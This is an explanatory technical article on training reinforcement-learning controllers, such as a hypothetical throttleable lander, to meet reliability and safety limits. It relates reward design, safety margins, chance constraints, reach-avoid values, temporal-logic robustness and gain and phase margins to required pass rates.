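# Training Learned Controllers to Meet Reliability and Safety Requirements

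## Requirements, margins and trained controllers

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a rocket, it reads height and speed and sets the throttle. In a fusion experiment, it reads the shape of the plasma and sets the currents in the surrounding coils. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from equations of motion. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries commands, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that the score tends to rise. The trained function is called a control policy and is usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters.

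The people who must approve the machine judge it by limits, which are values that a physical quantity must not cross, rather than by a score. They want to know how far the machine stays from those limits. Because wind, mass and sensor error change from one use to the next, they also state how often the limits must hold. Training a controller to meet these reliability and safety requirements means relating its training score to the limits, the distance from them and how often they must hold, and then checking the result.

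In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an uncrewed lander descends on one throttleable engine. Its vertical touchdown speed must be 2.0 m/s or less in at least 99% of landings.

### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

Training usually starts in a simulator, because a half-trained policy can wreck hardware. The simulator advances the lander in short steps, say ten per second. At each step, the policy turns the lander's state (height, descent speed and remaining fuel) into a command, here a throttle setting. The simulator then computes the next state, including any randomness the engineers have built in, such as gusts. Each step also has a reward, a single number calculated by a rule that an engineer has defined in advance. For the lander, it might be a small penalty for fuel burnt and a large one at touchdown that grows with speed. A complete trial from release to the ground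 is a run, which machine-learning papers call an episode or a rollout.

Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, gives the standard objective. The return from step $t$ is the discounted total of the rewards that follow,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The discount matters more than it may seem to. In a thirty-second descent the touchdown lies about 300 steps ahead of the start, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ its reward counts there for about 5% of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it counts for about 74%. Whoever sets $\gamma$ has already decided something about how much a hard landing matters.

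The most direct way to raise the expected return is the policy gradient, an estimate from sampled runs of how to change the policy's parameters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the theorem behind it to Williams (1992), for runs that end, and to Sutton and colleagues (2000), for the general discounted case. It relies on a policy that is slightly random during training: for each state the network gives a probability distribution over commands, and the program draws one. After a run of $T$ steps, the update in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is

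$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\, G_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the command $a_k$ in the state $s_k$. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes that command more probable, and $G_k$, the return from that step on, scales the size of the update. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the update therefore makes commands more probable if they led to high returns and less probable if they led to low ones.

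Suppose that in some state the policy draws its throttle from a normal distribution with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.05, and the draw is 0.65. The gradient with respect to the mean is the deviation divided by the variance, $0.05/0.0025 = 20$. If the return is +3, the step size is 0.0001 and the discount is negligible, the mean rises by 0.006 to 0.606. A return of −3 would have lowered it to 0.594. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also describes this reversal. In practice, programs subtract a baseline from the return, roughly the return expected from that state. Without it, if all rewards were positive, the updates would reinforce every sampled command, good or bad, by different amounts.

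This update contains no derivative of the simulator, so an engineer can train against a black-box simulator with contact forces and switching valves, as long as it produces runs. The method is also local. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that the gradient gives only a direction from the current parameters, with no guarantee of reaching the best policy. The figure of 2.0 m/s does not appear in the formula, so it can affect training only through the rewards.

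### What a reliability requirement contains

A requirement that at least 99% of landings succeed can be tested only if it also specifies what counts as a success, which conditions it covers, and how confidently the 99% rate must be demonstrated.

It is easy to misdefine the event that a reliability requirement counts. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026) reports 96,656 simulated landings that met its success rule, which covered distance from the centre of the pad and horizontal and vertical touchdown speeds. The rule left out tilt, so the paper warns against reading its success rate as a rate of upright landings. Tilt in the successful runs averaged 4.9 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2.8, but the upright rate can't be calculated from that average. It requires a count of the runs that meet all four conditions,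 on distance, the two speeds and tilt.

The same arithmetic applies to any machine with several limits. If a lander meets each of four limits in 99% of runs, it meets all four in between 96% and 99% of runs. The share is 96% if each failed run breaks only one limit, and 99% if the same runs break all four. The pass rate that matters for a requirement is the probability that a run meets every limit.

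A controller's pass rate depends on the distribution of conditions it is tested under. *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.9998 over 100,000 simulated runs. Its final-stage environment draws the starting distance from the pad uniformly between 1,000 and 1,500 units, so the reported rate is no evidence about starts from 2,000 units. The pass rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a lander policy passes 99.9% of landings in calm air and 95% in gusts. If gusts occur in 10% of landings, its overall pass rate is 99.4%, which satisfies a 99% requirement. If they occur in 30%, the same policy's pass rate is 98.4%, which does not.

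Confidence differs from the required probability, though both are expressed as percentages. A policy's true pass rate is fixed, but engineers can't observe it. They see only a finite number of runs, which an inferior policy may pass by luck. According to *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, a NASA paper, verification typically has to show that a vehicle meets a requirement in at least a stated percentage of cases, with, for example, "10% consumer risk or 90% confidence". Consumer risk is the chance that the customer accepts a vehicle that does not reach the stated percentage. The number of runs needed to limit this risk rises steeply as the permitted failure probability shrinks.

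Published success rates can be misleading. The far-range landing study reports a rate of 0.99980 ± 0.01414, where the second number is the standard deviation of single outcomes scored as 1 or 0. The sampling error of the rate over 100,000 runs is much smaller, about 0.00004, but it covers only random variation between runs. If the simulator has the wrong engine lag, more runs will not reveal the mistake.

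### Margins, factors of safety and spread

Engineers used safety margins and factors of safety to stay within limits long before they wrote requirements as probabilities. The safety margin of a run is the distance between the limit and the value actually reached, and it is negative if the machine crosses the limit. If the limit on landing speed is 2 m/s, a landing at 1.6 m/s has a margin of 0.4 m/s and one at 2.1 m/s has a margin of −0.1 m/s. The factor of safety of a design is the ratio of what the system can bear to what its designers expect it to bear.

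Engineers use factors of safety because loads, materials and calculations are all uncertain. A textbook quoted in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability* (Elishakoff, 2001) suggests that "factor of ignorance" would be a better name. Structural reliability theory replaces that single number with two random quantities, the load (the stress on a part) and the resistance (the part's strength). Reliability is the probability that the load does not exceed the resistance. Elishakoff lists four ways to define a factor of safety for random loads and resistances, and works mostly with the central factor, which is the mean resistance divided by the mean load.

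For the lander, the load is the touchdown speed and the resistance is the 2.0 m/s limit. Suppose two trained policies both produce touchdown speeds that are roughly normally distributed.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean touchdown speed | 1.30 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Average safety margin | 0.70 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| Factor of safety | 1.54 | 1.67 |
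| Mean to limit, in standard deviations | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Pass rate | 99.0% | 97.7% |

Policy B lands more gently on average than policy A and has the larger factor of safety, but it fails the requirement that A just meets. B crosses the limit in about 23 landings out of 1,000, against about 10 for A, because its landings vary more (second row). A factor of safety compares two averages and does not include spread, while the pass rate depends on how many standard deviations lie between the mean and the limit.

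Elishakoff's formula for a normal load and a fixed resistance puts the missing term back:

$$R = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-1}{v}\right)$$

$R$ is the reliability, $s$ the central factor of safety, $v$ the standard deviation of the load divided by its mean, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For policy A, $v$ is 0.23 and the formula gives a reliability of 99.0%; for policy B, $v$ is 0.33 and it gives 97.7%. The formula can also be solved for the factor of safety needed to reach a required reliability. For 99%, the factor is 1.54 with A's value of $v$ and 1.78 with B's. Elishakoff concludes from such results that factors of safety and reliability can coexist, provided that engineers set the required reliability first and derive the factor from it. That seems right, but the derivation requires knowing $v$, which engineers have not yet measured for a newly trained policy.

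The reliability that a factor of safety gives also depends on the shape of the distribution. Elishakoff considers a load with a Rayleigh distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer upper tail, whose standard deviation is 52% of its mean. Reaching 99% reliability then takes a factor of 2.42. A normal load with the same relative spread would need only 2.21, and a designer who wrongly assumed a normal load and used that factor would get a reliability of about 97.8%. In another example, an exponentially distributed stress averages 50 megapascals and the strength averages 100, so the factor of safety is 2, but the reliability is only 86%. The normal curve is only an approximation for the lander too, since it gives about one in 740 of policy B's landings a speed below zero, which is impossible.

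Resistance can vary as well. When load and resistance are independent and both normal, the reliability is $\Phi(\beta)$, where the reliability index $\beta$ is the average margin divided by the margin's standard deviation. The margin's variance is the sum of the variances of load and resistance. Suppose the lander's legs fail at 2.0 m/s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s from one set of legs to the next. Policy A's index then drops from 2.33 to 1.94 and its reliability to 97.4%, with no change to the policy. Sometimes no safety factor is large enough to meet a reliability requirement, because, as Elishakoff shows, the index can never exceed the mean resistance divided by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the legs' strength were half its mean, the best attainable reliability would be 97.7%, however softly the policy landed.

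Acar, Kale and Haftka estimate in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety* that the traditional aircraft safety factor of 1.5 would, on its own, correspond to a failure probability between one in 100 and one in 1,000. Aircraft are safer than that because designers also make conservative choices at every stage of the design. A trained policy has no such additional conservatism unless someone adds it.

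### The origin of chance constraints

Structural reliability formulas give the probability of failure for an existing design. Choosing the best plan subject to a cap on that probability is a separate problem, which arose in the oil business. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) studied how to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather, in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. Charnes and Cooper (1959) then presented the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, as a way to find decision rules for planning over time under uncertainty.

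Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that chance constraints arose from work for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The first model treated the problem as a game against nature, in which the weather was always the worst possible. That "clairvoyant malevolence" seemed a poor description of weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some winters could produce a demand that it had no means of meeting, and investigation showed that this had already happened several times. The planners therefore wanted a rule that would hold almost always. They gave the weather a probability distribution and imposed a chance constraint, which requires the plan to satisfy the rule with at least a stated probability.

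Two details of the early work carry over to trained controllers. First, the problem was to find a decision rule, a function from what the planner has observed so far to what to do next, and a control policy is the same kind of function. Second, Charnes and colleagues distinguished individual chance constraints, which set a probability for each condition, from a joint constraint, which sets one probability for all the conditions holding together. The lander with four limits needs a joint constraint if the requirement concerns whole landings.

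### An average and a probability

A chance-constrained problem optimises one quantity, such as expected cost, while keeping a probability at or above a stated level. Standard reinforcement learning has no such constraint, and training aims only to raise the average total reward per run. Farhi points out that a policy can score well on average and still have a significant probability of catastrophic failure. Farhi's example is a traveller with a deadline, for whom the route with the shortest expected time may not be the one most likely to get them there on time.

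Including the limits in the score does not by itself ensure that the highest-scoring policy meets them. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy that usually passes by a wide margin and otherwise fails can outscore one that always passes narrowly. If a pass scores its margin and a failure scores zero, a policy that passes nine times in ten with a margin of 1.0 averages 0.9, while one that always passes with a margin of 0.1 averages 0.1.

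The lander's two policies show the same reversal with less extreme numbers. Suppose the reward for each landing is its safety margin, 2.0 m/s minus the touchdown speed, which seems to match the requirement. Policy A then averages 0.70 and policy B averages 0.80, even though A meets the requirement and B fails it. More training would not correct the ranking, because B is the better policy by this measure.

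## Writing safety margins into the reward

If the reward equals the safety margin, a change of 0.1 metres per second in the margin changes the reward by the same amount whether the controller is near the limit or far from it. Engineers can instead train against a stricter limit, penalise the controller for getting close to the limit, score each run by its worst moment, or disturb the control loop during training by as much as it must tolerate in use.

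### Training against a tighter limit

The simplest change keeps 2.0 m/s in the requirement and trains to a lower figure. If $v_T$ is the touchdown speed and $m$ the tightening, the reward at touchdown becomes

$$r_T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_T \le 2.0 - m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $m = 0.3$, a landing at 1.8 m/s earns no reward in training, although it would pass in service. This margin allows for effects the simulator omits, such as a sluggish valve, but it also makes failures more common in training. Policy A, which meets the real requirement, exceeds 1.7 m/s in about 91 of 1,000 landings, roughly nine times as often as it exceeds 2.0 m/s.

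Tightening the limit too far can make training prefer a less safe policy. At 1.7 m/s, policy A passes 90.9% of the time and policy B 89.4%, so training ranks them correctly. At 1.6 m/s they tie. At 1.5 m/s, B passes 77.3% of the time and A only 74.8%, so training would prefer B even though it fails the real requirement. This happens because the requirement concerns rare hard landings, while a very tight limit mostly measures how gentle the ordinary ones are. If the limit is tighter than the engine can achieve, no run succeeds, so every return is zero and so is the policy gradient.

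### Penalties that grow near the limit

A pass-or-fail reward gives landings at 1.71 and 3.0 m/s the same zero. A penalty can tell them apart. One choice for the lander is

$$p(v_T) = \left(\frac{\max(0,\; v_T - 1.5)}{0.5}\right)^2$$

which is zero up to 1.5 m/s, 1 at the limit and 4 at 2.5 m/s. The engineer subtracts $w\,p(v_T)$ from the rest of the reward, and the weight $w$ sets the exchange rate between closeness to the limit and everything else.

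Suppose a lander earns 10 points for landing and has three options. A quick descent loses 4 points for fuel and touches down at 2.2 m/s. A careful descent loses 7 points for fuel and touches down at 1.6 m/s. Hovering until the simulator's time limit loses 9 points for fuel and earns no landing points.

| Behaviour | Score, $w = 1$ | Score, $w = 10$ | Score, $w = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick descent, 2.2 m/s | 4.0 | −13.6 | −778 |
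| Careful descent, 1.6 m/s | 3.0 | 2.6 | −13 |
| Hovering, no landing | −9 | −9 | −9 |

With a weight of 1, the quick descent scores highest even though it breaks the limit, because it saves three points of fuel and adds only about two points of penalty. With a weight of 400, even the careful descent loses 16 points to the penalty, so hovering scores highest, though a real lander that hovered would run out of fuel and fall. The careful descent scores highest for any weight between about 1.6 and 300.

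That range comes from comparing finished policies, and it may be narrower during training. A half-trained policy that attempts the careful descent might hit the ground at 2.5 m/s, for a score of $3 - 4w$, which is worse than hovering for every weight above 3. Since the policy gradient follows local improvements, a weight of 10 could work for the finished policy but push a half-trained one toward hovering. Engineers can start with a small weight and raise it, and some algorithms adjust the weight automatically to keep an average cost below a cap.

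In *Adaptive Generalized ZEM-ZEV Feedback Guidance for Planetary Landing* (2020), Furfaro, Scorsoglio and colleagues used a cost function of this kind for a simulated Mars lander. It added up fuel use and the squared errors in final position and final velocity, each with its own weight. The lander also had to keep its approach above a 4-degree slope, and breaking that limit ended the run and added a penalty. Without the penalty, a run that ended early could score well because it burned no more fuel.

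Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, tested two penalty weights on a simulated point that had to reach a target box without touching any obstacle. Reaching the target earned 1, and touching an obstacle subtracted either 0.1 or 1. Policies trained on the sum did decently only with the larger penalty, and even then their paths often passed close to obstacles. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, policies trained on the sum failed to steer around them when starting from the central region. The penalty applied only on contact, so the reward was no higher for staying well clear of an obstacle than for narrowly missing it.

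### Scoring a run by its worst moment

The touchdown limit applies once per run, but many limits apply throughout it. Suppose the lander must never tilt by more than 10 degrees, and compare two short runs.

| | Tilt at each step (degrees) | Margins (degrees) | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 4, 5, 11, 4, 3 | 6, 5, −1, 6, 7 | 23 | −1 |
| Run 2 | 7, 7, 8, 7, 7 | 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 14 | 2 |

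Run 1 breaks the limit and has the higher sum, because four comfortable steps outweigh one bad one. The minimum allows no such trade.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, works with minima of this kind. Let $l(s)$ be the margin in state $s$. The safety value $V(s)$ is the largest worst-moment margin that any policy can secure from $s$ onwards. If it is zero or more, some policy can keep the machine within its limits. If it is negative, none can. For a system without randomness, where each command leads to one next state $s'$, the value satisfies

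$$V(s) = \min\{\, l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\}$$

In words, the worst moment is either now or later, and the best command $a$ makes the worst later moment as good as possible. The classical method computes $V$ on a grid of states. Its time and memory use grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about five.

Reinforcement learning can estimate such a value from sampled runs instead, but its convergence proofs need an equation with one solution, and this one can have many. Take a hovering state with a margin of 3 that leads back to itself. The equation reads $V = \min\{3, V\}$, which holds for every number up to 3. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved the problem with a discounted version:

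$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\{\, l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\}$$

For the hovering state, only $V = 3$ now satisfies the equation. In general, each application of the right-hand side multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate value functions by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, and trained policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

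Discounting can make the safety value positive even when a violation is coming, as in Run 1. If the final margin of 7 persists and $\gamma = 0.9$, the safety values, computed from the last step to the first, are 7, 6, −1, −0.4 and 0.24. The starting value is positive, although the lander breaks the limit two steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the starting value is −0.87, much closer to the true −1, but the problem returns when the violation is further away. If the margin stays at 6 until it drops to −1, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a positive value when the violation is at least 16 steps ahead, or 1.6 seconds at ten steps per second. A factor of 0.9999 raises that threshold to 1,542 steps.

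Recent work treats the discounted value as an approximation. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a good approximation that takes many samples to learn. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) relies on the fact that the discounted equation approaches the exact one as $\gamma$ nears 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted formulations achieved convergence by changing what the value means, and proposes an update that preserves the boundary between reachable and unreachable states.

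A worst-moment score for tilt alone would still let the lander hover for ever. Reach-avoid objectives close that gap by requiring the machine to reach a target as well. Let $h(s)$ be a target margin that is positive inside the target and negative outside it. The score of a run is then

$$\max_{\tau}\; \min\Big\{\, h(s_\tau),\; \min_{\kappa \le \tau} l(s_\kappa) \Big\}$$

The reach-avoid value is positive only if the run reaches the target at some time $\tau$ and has broken no limit up to then. (Hsu and colleagues use the opposite signs.) Their discounted version is conservative. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that a run ends at the current step. A run that ends before breaking a tilt limit or reaching its target counts as safe under the safety-only value but as a failure under the reach-avoid value. Hsu and colleagues prove that the exact discounted solution never indicates success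 from a state where success is impossible.

The proof does not cover a neural network's estimate of that solution. A false success is a state where the network predicted a safe arrival but the trained policy failed. The reported false-success rate was 20% on a simulated lunar lander with six state variables, and 6.6% and 7.9% on two versions of a simple steered car.

### A 2026 test of a worst-moment objective

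Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combined the safety value with an ordinary task reward $r$. Without the terms for outside disturbances, their value for taking command $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\, K l(s)\} + \gamma \min\{\, r + \mathbb{E}[V(s')],\; K Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \,\}$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the best command in the next state, $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the discounted safety value of the policy in training, and $K$ is a scale factor. The scaled safety value caps expected future reward. Near a limit, $Q_{\text{safe}}$ falls and becomes the smaller term, so the best command is the one that restores the margin.

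They trained a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated tasks with walking, hopping and balancing robots. A second network learned to disturb each robot so as to make it break a limit or stall. Every method had five training runs per task, and each resulting policy had 300 test runs. The comparison included a safety filter, which overrides the commands of a separately trained policy near a limit, and PPO-Lag, which adjusts a penalty weight to cap the average cost. Four of the tasks show the range of results, as mean reward and mean cost per run:

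| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267; 0.03 | 1,170; 0.00 | 1,074; 0.97 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999; 0.00 | 1,000; 0.00 | 506; 0.60 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit (v0) | 1,783; 0.00 | 986; 0.01 | 2,214; 152.87 |
| Walker with speed limit (v1) | 2,057; 0.02 | 576; 0.21 | 1,178; 1.52 |

JointSAC's highest mean cost on any task was 0.03, on the hopper. On the half-cheetah, PPO-Lag earned more reward than JointSAC, but its mean cost was 152.87 with a standard deviation of 341.14, which is consistent with a very high cost in one of the five training runs. With PCPO, another method that caps average cost, the four-legged robot walked backwards and failed at its task, earning mean rewards of −1,510 and −2,916 on the two versions.

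These are good results for a worst-moment objective, but they do not measure reliability. If every run that breaks a limit has a cost of at least 1, a mean cost of 0.03 means at most 3% of hopper runs broke one, which would not establish a 99% pass rate. An adversary also set the test conditions, so the results are weak evidence of how often the robot would fail in ordinary use.

The theory behind JointSAC promises that an exact solution stays safe at all times, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks this promise. The problem of choosing a weight also survives in $K$. For the best safe task performance, their proof asks for

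$$K \ge \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that occurs among the safe policies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $K$ must be at least 1,010. Such large scales can make training numerically unstable, so in practice they tune $K$ by hand, as high as it will go.

### Timed requirements as a signed margin

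Requirements often include times, such as a deadline for landing. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, and its robustness score gives each statement a signed margin. For a condition $f(x) \le \mu$, *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines the score as $\mu - f(x)$, which for the touchdown limit is the safety margin. According to *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a positive score implies that the run satisfies the statement, and the size of the score shows how strongly.

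Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, set out the rules for longer statements, with $\rho$ for the score:

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| not $\phi$ | $-\rho(\phi)$ |
| $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ | the smaller of $\rho(\phi_1)$ and $\rho(\phi_2)$ |
| $\phi_1$ or $\phi_2$ | the larger of the two |
| always $\phi$ between times $a$ and $b$ | the lowest $\rho(\phi)$ in that interval |
| eventually $\phi$ between times $a$ and $b$ | the highest $\rho(\phi)$ in that interval |

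The wording of a statement needs care. "Within 30 seconds, be on the ground at 2.0 m/s or less" looks right for the lander, but a lander that hits the ground at 5 m/s and then lies still satisfies it. A better version has two parts: the lander's height must fall to 0.1 m or less within 30 seconds, and at every moment either the height exceeds 0.1 m or the speed is at most 2.0 m/s. With height $h_t$ and speed $v_t$, and each difference divided by its limit so that metres and metres per second are comparable, the score is

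$$\rho = \min\left\{ \max_{t \le 30} \frac{0.1 - h_t}{0.1},\;\; \min_{t \le 30} \max\left\{ \frac{h_t - 0.1}{0.1},\; \frac{2.0 - v_t}{2.0} \right\} \right\}$$

A lander that covers the last metre at a steady 1.7 m/s and stops on the ground scores 0.15, which corresponds to its margin of 0.3 m/s. One that hovers at 5 m for the whole 30 seconds scores −49. The divisors affect the size of a score and which condition sets the minimum, but they cannot make a failed run pass.

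The score is hard to use as a training signal because it depends on the whole history of a run. The policy may need a record of what has already happened, and the exact score may not be available until the run ends. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) handles unfinished runs with an interval that must contain the final score. For example, if the smallest tilt margin so far is 2 degrees, the final score for "always within the tilt limit" can be no higher than 2, but it may be lower.

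Meng and colleagues' method, TGPO, assigns a time to each part of a statement, so "eventually reach A and eventually reach B" might become "reach A at step 35 and B at step 120". It rewards the policy based on its distance to the current goal, and also for reaching each goal and completing the task. It subtracts a penalty for each broken condition and adds the robustness score at the final step. They tested TGPO on five simulated systems, from a point moving in a plane to a four-legged robot, with ten statements per system, seven training runs for each and 512 starting states. The strongest version succeeded in 87.5% of cases on the point system, 86.5% on a quadrotor and 61.6% on the four-legged robot. Most competing methods stayed below 10% on the quadrotor and the four-legged robot, although each had ten attempts per starting state and kept the best.

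An ablation on the point system also tested the reward with parts removed. Training on the robustness score alone gave a success rate of 11.7%. Adding a penalty for broken conditions raised it to 46.9%, and adding a distance reward as well raised it to 84.6%. The complete method reached 89.0%, still far below the lander's 99%. The robustness score encodes the requirement exactly, but most of the improvement came from cruder terms with hand-set weights. The penalty weight ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 across the five systems.

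### Gain and phase margins as perturbations

Control engineers have long used a different pair of margins, which concern the feedback loop rather than a physical limit. The controller measures an error and issues a correction, the correction changes the error, and the controller measures again. The loop gain is the strength of this response, and the gain margin is the factor by which it can rise before errors start to grow. Engineers express a factor $k$ in decibels as $20\log_{10} k$, so a margin of 6 dB means the gain can roughly double before that happens.

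The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can bear, written as an angle at the frequency where the loop gain equals one. A delay of $\tau$ seconds shifts an oscillation of $\omega$ radians per second by $\omega\tau$ radians. A phase margin of 45 degrees, or $\pi/4$ radians, at 5 radians per second therefore allows an extra delay of

$$\tau = \frac{\pi/4}{5} \approx 0.16 \text{ s}$$

To train for these margins, the simulator can alter the policy's command before it reaches the engine:

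$$u^{\text{applied}}(t) = \bar{u} + k\,\big(u(t-\tau) - \bar{u}\big)$$

where $u$ is the policy's command and $\bar{u}$ is the steady command, here the throttle that holds a constant descent speed. Some runs use $k = 2$ with no delay, others use $k = 1$ with a delay of 0.16 s, and the rest leave the command alone. The reward stays the same, and a policy loses reward if its loop becomes unstable in the altered runs.

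A one-line model shows what the altered runs add. Suppose the policy corrects a fraction $c$ of the speed error $e$ at each step, so that $e_{t+1} = (1 - kc)\,e_t$, where $k$ scales the gain and is 1 in ordinary training. With $c = 0.8$, the error shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. With $c = 1.2$, it shrinks just as fast but changes sign each time, so ordinary training does little to favor either policy. When the gain is doubled ($k = 2$), the first policy multiplies the error by −0.6 at each step and still settles, but the second multiplies it by −1.4, so an error of 0.1 m/s grows to about 2.9 m/s in ten steps. The gain margin is 8.0 dB for the first policy and 4.4 dB for the second.

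The classical margins allow for one change at a time, so training runs that combine doubled gain with added delay are a stricter test than the requirement. A policy facing a delay needs its own recent commands among its inputs, because some of them have not yet taken effect. A controller that holds each command for 0.1 s already adds an average delay of about 0.05 s, which causes 14 degrees of phase lag at 5 radians per second.

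Gain and phase margins describe linear loops, in which doubling an error doubles the correction. A neural network's gain is the slope of its command with respect to its inputs, and that slope changes with the operating point (a particular height, speed and mass). Engines are also nonlinear. For example, if steady descent takes 60% throttle, the policy can add at most 40 percentage points, so a correction of 25 points cannot double. A 6 dB margin found for small errors near one operating point therefore may not hold for large errors or at other operating points.

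*Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Jansen, 2024) describes how to measure margins with the same two alterations, adding gain to find the gain margin and delay to find the phase margin. The thesis studies a learned pitch controller for a Cessna Citation II and fits simple linear models to its response. It also examines the controller at other altitudes and airspeeds and with the centre of gravity moved forward and aft. This kind of repetition is needed because the margins are valid only locally.

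### When a margin implies a pass rate

A margin guarantees reliability only if there is a proven bound on how far results stray from the average, though engineers sometimes treat the margin itself as a guarantee. Suppose touchdown speed averages 1.7 m/s and must not exceed the usual limit of 2.0 m/s. If engineers can prove that the speed never strays more than 0.3 m/s from its average, every landing will meet the limit. Without such a bound, the pass rate depends on the spread, as it does with a factor of safety. The table assumes the same average and limit. Its last column uses Cantelli's inequality, which says that the chance of exceeding the average by at least $k$ standard deviations is at most $1/(1+k^2)$, whatever the shape of the distribution.

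| Standard deviation | Pass rate if speeds are normal | Lowest possible pass rate for any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | above 99.99% | 97.3% |
| 0.10 m/s | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 0.20 m/s | 93.3% | 69.2% |
| 0.30 m/s | 84.1% | 50.0% |

With the same margin of 0.3 m/s, the pass rate can therefore be above or below the requirement. Engineers who know only the average and the standard deviation can be sure of a pass rate of at least 99% only if the standard deviation is about 0.03 m/s or less.

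Worst-moment scores have the same problem because they take the minimum within each run, but training still averages across runs. The touchdown limit applies only at touchdown, so the average worst-moment score equals the average margin, and policy B still scores higher than policy A. Randomness within a run has a similar effect. Rao and colleagues use the expected safety value of the next state. If a command leads to a value of +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, the expected value is 0.8, so the command looks safe despite a 10% chance of entering a state from which failure is unavoidable.

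To measure reliability, a value function must represent a probability rather than a distance. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a value function that gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target without a violation.

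## Why a pass rate is hard to optimise directly

If a landing earns a reward of 1 for meeting every limit and 0 otherwise, the expected reward per run is the pass rate, and the policy gradient applies to it as it does to any other reward. Policy A would correctly score higher than policy B, at 0.990 against 0.977. However, a pass-or-fail reward carries little information about how to improve a policy, especially one that is very bad or very good.

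### The gradient of a pass rate

Let $I(\xi)$ be 1 if the run $\xi$ meets every limit and 0 if it does not, and let $p_\theta(\xi)$ be the probability of that run under a policy with parameters $\theta$. The pass rate is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[I(\xi)] = \sum_{\xi} p_\theta(\xi)\, I(\xi)$$

Only $p_\theta$ depends on the parameters. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, I(\xi)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\xi) \,\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, I(\xi) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

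The second step works because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each command, and each next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the command terms contain $\theta$.

*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also writes a failure probability as the expected value of an indicator. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the gradient for limits that apply throughout a run, where $I$ is a product of indicators, one per step. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that each command is then judged by the outcome of the whole run, not only by what follows it, because a run that breaks a limit early has failed whatever happens next.

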